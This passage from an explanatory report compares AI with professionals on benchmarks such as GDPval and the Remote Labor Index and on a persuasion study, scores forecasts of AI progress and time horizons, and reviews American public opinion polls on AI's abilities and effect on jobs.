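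The test also allows no conversation or second attempt. A real technician could call the drummer to ask about the loudspeaker, and could correct the plot after the first venue complained. Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval leaves out work that requires much communication, unwritten know-how, confidential data or specialized company software. Some of these omissions hide human strengths, but the lack of a second attempt may also put the models at a disadvantage, as in METR's test of software patches.

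As in medicine, an average can hide rare catastrophic failures. The researchers had other experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human expert's. About 29% of their ratings were for work unfit for use, including roughly 3% for work that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 had won 39% of its comparisons and so lost at most 61%, which means that catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of all its work.

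Even a low rate of catastrophic mistakes could cancel the savings from using AI. The average task costs $361 in an expert's time. If 1.8% of the AI's work were catastrophic and experts never made such mistakes, the AI would save nothing once the average catastrophe cost about $20,000. Experts do make such mistakes, but the researchers did not measure how often. Newer models may fail less often, but nobody has published the same breakdown for them.

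The obvious protection is for an expert to check everything, which takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for a task, if the expert redoes any work that isn't good enough, as

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time (about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5), R is the time to review the result (109 minutes), w is the model's win rate (0.39), and H is the time an expert needs to do the task (404 minutes). The total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as an expert, but only 1.12 times as fast with review and repairs included.

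If experts could use GPT-5.5's work whenever it won or tied, and nothing else changed, the total time would fall to about 175 minutes, making the work 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make it only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. These estimates somewhat understate the speedup from AI, since companies also review their employees' work, and reviewers get faster with practice.

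Finally, OpenAI sells the kind of system the test measures. It chose the occupations and used its own models to help screen the tasks. But it reported that a competitor's model came first, and it released 220 tasks so that others could repeat the test. However, developers can now train models on those tasks, deliberately or not. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent test with private tasks.

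### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is such a test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. All but ten of the projects are private.

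An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Like wins plus ties, it counts work of equal quality as a success.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The newest scores are from July 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The best score rose sixfold in nine months, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the best agent tested failed on about five projects in six.

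In one project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a pointed oval stone instead of its rectangular one, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the small claws that hold the stone were too crude for professional work. In another, a client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail.

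An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to save money, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its high pass rate is a reason for caution about any benchmark that relies on AI judges for absolute scores, especially if the judge can't use the software that a client would.

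### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work each benchmark contains. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The RLI has many projects in 3D design, architecture, animation and audio, which freelancers do in specialized programs using a mouse. Agents are still weak at operating these programs and at seeing or hearing what is wrong with the result.

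A whole project also gives an agent more ways to fail. If a project has ten parts and the agent has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. A client who wanted matching floor plans, furniture layouts and pictures won't accept a set that is only mostly good. In the RLI's early results, 36% of failed projects were incomplete, and 15% had parts that didn't match, such as pictures of the same house that showed it differently.

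The number of hours a project takes is a less likely explanation. On the RLI, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a musician can do quickly.

The RLI's evaluators also agreed with one another much more often (94.4%) than GDPval's graders did (71%), partly because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 96% of projects at random would agree 92% of the time. GDPval's graders had the harder job of choosing between two pieces of work that were often both usable.

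Neither score is an estimate of the share of all professional work that AI can do. GDPval is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether AI can draft its reports, and the RLI is more relevant to one that needs an animated advertisement. Both tests leave out physical work and dealing with clients.

### Changing minds and raising money

Both tests judge finished work by comparing it with a professional's, but researchers can measure the effect of some work directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion this way, with 6,923 participants who chatted by text with a person or an AI and were not told which. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the study.

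In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. From the change in their ratings, the researchers subtracted the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

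| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their small improvement could be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

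In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A charity that raises money by text message should therefore care whether the AI's claims are true, even if the reason for its advantage may not matter to them.

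The result may not extend to in-person conversations, where an AI can't deliver 300 words in an instant and a canvasser can use tone and expression. The participants were also talking to strangers, so a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either group. Five to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

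### From tasks to jobs

People often use results like these to predict that AI will replace professionals. They argue that a job is a collection of tasks, so if AI can do each task as well as a professional and more cheaply, an employer will have no reason to keep the professional.

GDPval's 220 public tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations, or about 14%. Registered nurses are among the 44, but GDPval tests only nursing work that can be delivered as a computer file. A model could win every nursing comparison without being able to change a dressing or notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. A high score is therefore better evidence about an accountant's job than a nurse's, though accountants also do work that GDPval leaves out, such as getting missing papers from a client.

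The tasks that remain can keep a person employed, as they have for radiologists. Reviewing the AI's work may also become a larger part of the job. Even where AI could do every task, employers need time to reorganize. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules.

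Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, discusses the rise in RLI scores as a contest between AI's growing abilities and people's comparative advantage. Comparative advantage is the idea that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour spent typing is an hour without legal fees. Similarly, companies could keep paying people for the work where AI's lead is smallest, as long as there isn't enough computing power for AI to do everything. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have some work to do, and that work may not pay well if computing becomes cheap.

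The argument is stronger as a prediction about the number of jobs than about whole occupations. Suppose a team of ten spends 40% of its time on reports, and AI halves the time that reports take. Eight people could then do the same work, even though AI can't do any one person's whole job. Whether the company dismisses two people depends on whether it has more work for them.

AI can most easily replace people who sell only one kind of task. A freelancer who makes logos has no other duties that would keep the client paying once an AI can make an acceptable logo. Logos were among the few things that AI agents could already make well enough in the RLI's early tests. Fundraisers who work only by text message are in a similar position, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect organizations could use AI to replace professional persuaders in text campaigns.

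## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Companies have already replaced many of the models in the tests described so far, so anyone planning a career or drafting a law also needs to know how fast AI is improving. Forecasters have made numerical predictions about this for years, and enough time has passed to check some of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments for predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly.

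Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
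| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it,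 and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### How the choice of questions affects the score

Todd published the scores in October 2026, before many of the forecasts' deadlines. Results can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 early, which shows it was too low, but nobody can tell that it was too high until the year is over. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, five too low and five too high. By October, results will have passed some of the low ones, but none of the high ones will have missed their deadline, so a count made then would show only underestimates.

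This can't explain a miss as large as 94% against 32%, and the question about work tasks had already reached its deadline. But it does make the near misses, such as the revenue forecast, weaker evidence. The outcomes are also related, because better models raise scores on every benchmark and increase subscription sales, so five misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake about the overall pace.

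The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, but most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Organizers tend to choose benchmarks on which models still do badly, because a nearly solved one leaves little to predict, and scores on these harder benchmarks have the most room to rise suddenly.

### Other surveys and the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters did better in a survey about progress during 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a hacking benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual), and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software problems (88% forecast, 81% actual). Oddly, their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's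 for 2026, though the two surveys may have counted different test results. Even so, it is too strong to say that "almost everyone" underestimated AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament supports Todd's view. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting and debating (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

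Experts have not always underestimated AI progress, though. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has by contrast predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. It describes how AI could automate programming and then surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes the scenario fits into 13 months would take 20. By July they had revised the figure to about 75%.

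The grade depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, while a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The grade also depends on which version of the forecast is compared with what happened. The forecasters had published a graph of time horizons that contained an error, and readers in 2025 could see only that graph. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central version of the model behind it.

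The accuracy of the scenario's individual predictions varied a lot. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for its largest AI company.

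### Human and AI forecasters

Predicting world events is expert work too, and AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with them on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks the models are close, partly because they have solved open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but independent results support his view.

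*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus with the ten best AI bots. The professionals as a team led by 0.26 points per question, a smaller gap than chance alone would usually produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so AI has roughly matched this expert baseline without passing it.

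### Company leaders' missed deadlines

AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four of them as missed. One was Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and the other three came from company leaders. Sam Altman had suggested that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

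The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and it counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd was more lenient and found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction fits that pattern fairly well, at least inside the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) rejects the prediction because AI wrote only 25% to 30% of the code at Google and Microsoft, but those figures date from late 2024 and April 2025, before the prediction's deadline.

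Musk's prediction does not fit Todd's rule. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) lists his successive dates. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any individual by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026. In September 2026 he said it would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or in 2028. Since 2024 the date has moved later each time, although Mehta describes the timeline as shrinking.

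According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The deadline for this official forecast is approaching. Since the forecast was made, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but nobody has run a comparable test in most other fields.

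### The argument from trends

Many people who expect AI to outperform professionals soon base their forecast on three claims rather than on anyone's authority: AI's measured ability has grown steadily, the causes of this growth will continue, and the measures reflect how well AI does professional work. If all three are true, AI will soon do professional work that takes people weeks or months.

The measure they cite most is METR's time horizon, which rates a model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

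A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because models finish tasks several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

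The best models' horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026. The number of doublings is

log₂(27 / 1) ≈ 4.75

Over 20 months, the horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average. The METR team estimates a doubling about every 3.6 months. At the team's rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in another year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

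### Why the doubling time is only approximate

METR used different tasks at the two dates. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which changed the estimates even for existing models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. By May the best models were so good that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November estimate uses new, harder tasks.

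Like errors in the human baseline, changes of that size affect the horizon more than the growth rate. If the March 2025 figure were 55% too low or too high, there would have been 4.1 to 5.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 3.7 to 4.9 months. The horizons themselves are much less certain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

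METR's 3.6-month figure comes from a trend across models, so it can differ from the 4.2 months between two points. It measures how quickly models are progressing to longer tasks, mostly in software, not how quickly they are improving at law or nursing.

AI time horizons have grown exponentially, but the growth rate has varied. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original estimate of the doubling time as seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025.

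| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR in January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR in January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR in November 2026 | Latest trend | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The last two rows might suggest that progress slowed during 2026, but the change of tasks could account for the whole difference.

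Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

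Forecasters can also overreact to a single new model. Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

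### Whether the growth will continue

Todd attributes recent progress to training on more data, practice on problems with rewards for success (reinforcement learning), letting models think for longer, and better software for agents. In March 2025 Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

The usual objection is that computing power can't keep growing so fast, because each step costs much more than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept this. In February they calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating all programming to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of about a year or less. They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that no company had yet done a substantially larger training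 run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, which would mean that models had improved a good deal without one.

AI could also make up for scarcer computing power by speeding up AI research. With access to Anthropic's internal evidence, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

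In November, *AI 2027* moved its forecasts to earlier dates, mainly because of this assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4%. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

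That is a big change to base on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The company's rate of progress could have doubled for a few months and then slowed again.

### Whether the tests track professional work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks mostly come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computers can score the results. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an employee who knows it well. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

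The bias towards checkable work affects training as well as testing. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue. Models may therefore be improving fastest at the work that is easiest to measure.

The argument could still hold if AI is less capable in other fields than in software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If AI's horizon in some profession is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles equally fast, AI's ability there is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

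Naam argues that the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing. The benchmark trend implies that the best models in September could complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's own research work, the equivalent task length was about 12 minutes, and it had grown much more slowly since June than the trend predicts. But this is one company's data over a few months, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks of every length are impossible, no AI can complete 80% of them at any length.

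The last parts of a job may also be the hardest to automate. If AI learns to do 95 of a job's 100 equal parts, a professional using it could do up to 20 times as much work, but the employer would still need the professional for the other five parts. Those parts may be the last because they are hard to check or to describe to a machine. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be.

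### Patel's and Erdil's dates

Until 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

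Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because automating everything takes longer than matching experts.

Patel's inference is strongest for work that a computer can check or score, such as mathematics and some AI research. It is weaker for fields such as law or management, where success is harder to define and may take years to appear. Still, Patel knew about these difficulties while holding the earlier view, and AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone who had made forecasts about it.

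### Why informed people expect too little

People are bad at projecting exponential growth by eye. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000 if the trend continued. Most answers were far too low. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans made the same mistake about coronavirus cases, seeing them as growing by a constant amount. Warning people about the error reduced it.

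Professional forecasters know what an exponential is, so this can't be the whole explanation for their results. Todd admits to making a subtler version of the mistake. While AI is improving steadily, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise next to 12% will be badly wrong, at least until the score gets close to 100%.

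In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd also hedged, often forecasting halfway between the old and new rates. This was reasonable given the evidence, but a small error in a growth rate compounds into a large error in the forecast. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sevenfold over 20 months, whereas METR's figures show that it grew 27-fold.

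Muehlhauser (2016) discusses the common view that people should discount new promises about AI because the field has a history of repeated hype. Even recently, some bold forecasts were wrong. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two.

### Who gains from promising too much

Company leaders have money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing, and that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Missed deadlines seem to do them little harm, since newspapers still report Musk's new dates. Other forecasters have interests too. *AI 2027* was written by people who want companies to pause or slow AI development, and an early date makes that look more urgent. People had accused Todd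 of believing the companies' hype, so he had reason to welcome the finding that progress was even faster.

These interests are a reason to check the forecasts, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Todd did with their own, but they are a poor guide to which forecasts were accurate. Superforecasters had much less to gain from optimism about AI than company leaders did, yet over these 18 months their forecasts were further from what happened than the leaders' were.

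## What the public believes about AI and human ability

In their annual survey, Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 to compare AI with people on particular tasks. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans rated AI below people on every task in both years. On several tasks, the share saying that AI does worse than people fell. Most of that drop was offset by more people saying that AI does about as well, while the share saying it does better barely rose.

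Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults in May. The last column of the table is approximate because it applies Gallup's reported changes to 2023 figures from Fox News.

| Task | AI does worse (2023) | Change | AI does worse (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending whom to hire | 69% | Almost none | About 69% |
| Driving a car | 68% | −7 points | About 61% |
| Giving medical advice | 62% | −5 points | About 57% |

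The share who say AI gives worse financial advice also fell, by six points. Helping students with homework was the only task on which the share who say AI does better rose, from 26% to 29%.

Rating AI below people on every task must mean that more respondents chose "worse" than "better" for each task, though those who chose "worse" weren't always a majority. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola) reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 thought AI helped students at least as well as a person did. MediaPost's *Consumers See AI Helping With Online Content, Shopping Advice* reports that 38% thought AI was better than people at customizing what people see online, while 32% thought it was worse. Gallup apparently did not ask about that task again in 2026.

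Gallup also asked how AI compares with "a person", without specifying whether that person was an expert. For medical advice, one respondent may have been thinking of a doctor and another of a relative with no medical training.

Views about harm, jobs and trust followed a different course.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 75% | 73% | 79% |
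| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |

Compared with 2023, Americans in 2026 thought slightly better of AI's abilities and trusted businesses slightly more, but were about as likely to say that AI does more harm than good. Gallup describes attitudes as cooling because they had improved until 2025.

### How a worse machine can cost jobs

Most people rate AI as worse than humans at driving, hiring and medical advice, yet 79% expect it to cause job losses. These views seem at odds, but many people must hold both. If 61% say AI drives worse than a person and 79% expect fewer jobs, at least 40% of adults must believe both, because the two percentages add up to 140%.

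These views are compatible. Gallup asked about AI's ability now but about jobs over the next 10 years, so respondents may expect AI to improve. Employers may also accept worse work if it costs much less. Suppose a call centre pays $10 for a person to handle a call, and people resolve 90% of calls. An AI costs $1 per call, resolves 70% and passes the rest to a person. Using the AI first cuts the average cost per call from $10 to $1 + 0.3 × $10 = $4, and the centre then needs people for only 30% of its calls.

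In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 20% of respondents said AI now does at least one task that previously went to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, so it was evidently good enough for them, though this doesn't show whether a colleague would have done better.

People may also have been thinking of jobs that Gallup's tasks don't cover. About three-quarters of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of cashiers, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

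Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed adults said in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. This is consistent with Gallup's 79%, because AI could reduce the total number of jobs while most workers kept theirs.

General dislike of AI could still influence the answers. In its 2024 survey, Gallup found that 88% of people who thought AI did more harm than good expected fewer jobs, compared with 59% of those who thought it did more good. But some people may dislike AI because they expect it to reduce jobs. Dislike also can't be the whole explanation, because most of those who thought AI did more good expected fewer jobs too.

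### AI experts and the public

McClain and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Between August and October, they also surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. They asked whether AI at that time would do better than "people whose job it is" to do each task, a clearer baseline than Gallup's.

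| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do better at driving people around | 19% | 51% |
| AI would do better at writing songs | 14% | 16% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| AI's effect on the United States will be positive | 17% | 56% |

Respondents were most likely to think AI would do better at medical diagnosis (26%) and least likely to think so for parole decisions (10%). Yet a simple tally of factors had rivalled prison psychiatrists on parole in 1928.

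The experts were much more impressed by AI's driving than the public was, but much less likely to expect fewer jobs overall. Beliefs about ability and jobs match better when both are about the same occupation. For example, the experts rated AI's driving higher and also expected more truck drivers to lose their jobs. Musicians are an exception, because the public was more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs for them, though hardly anyone in either group thought AI wrote better songs than people.

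Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots very or extremely helpful. Experts may use them more skilfully, or for work better suited to chatbots. The experts also earn their living from AI, and most have no special knowledge of driving or medicine.

The high share of men among the experts accounts for only about a sixth of the 39-point gap between them and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%.

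Forecasts scored since then suggest that the experts judged how fast AI would improve better than the public did. No such scores exist for the harm AI will do, and on that subject the two groups sometimes held similar views. For example, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and most people in both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

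Pew's 2026 surveys covered only the public. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of respondents expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, seven points more than in 2024. The share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023.

In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026). For AI's effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. The 31% isn't comparable with the 43% who told Pew in 2024 that AI was more likely to harm than benefit them, so it doesn't show that personal fears have faded. The 2026 question let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 27% did.

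### Judging AI by what people find hard

People who don't study test results have to guess what AI can do from a few examples. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested whether people assume that the same tasks are difficult for AI and humans. Participants predicted how people and ChatGPT would do on maths problems. Their predictions about people were fairly accurate, but they wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find harder. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, as Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism* explains.

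That mistake can make a useful tool harmful. Suppose a student working alone would solve 80% of 50 easy problems and 30% of 50 hard ones, while an AI would solve 70% of each. The student assumes the AI will solve nearly all the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones, so gives it only the easy ones.

| Who does the work | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
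| Student does everything | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| AI does the easy ones, student the hard ones | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| AI does everything | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Student does the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 40 | 35 | 75 |

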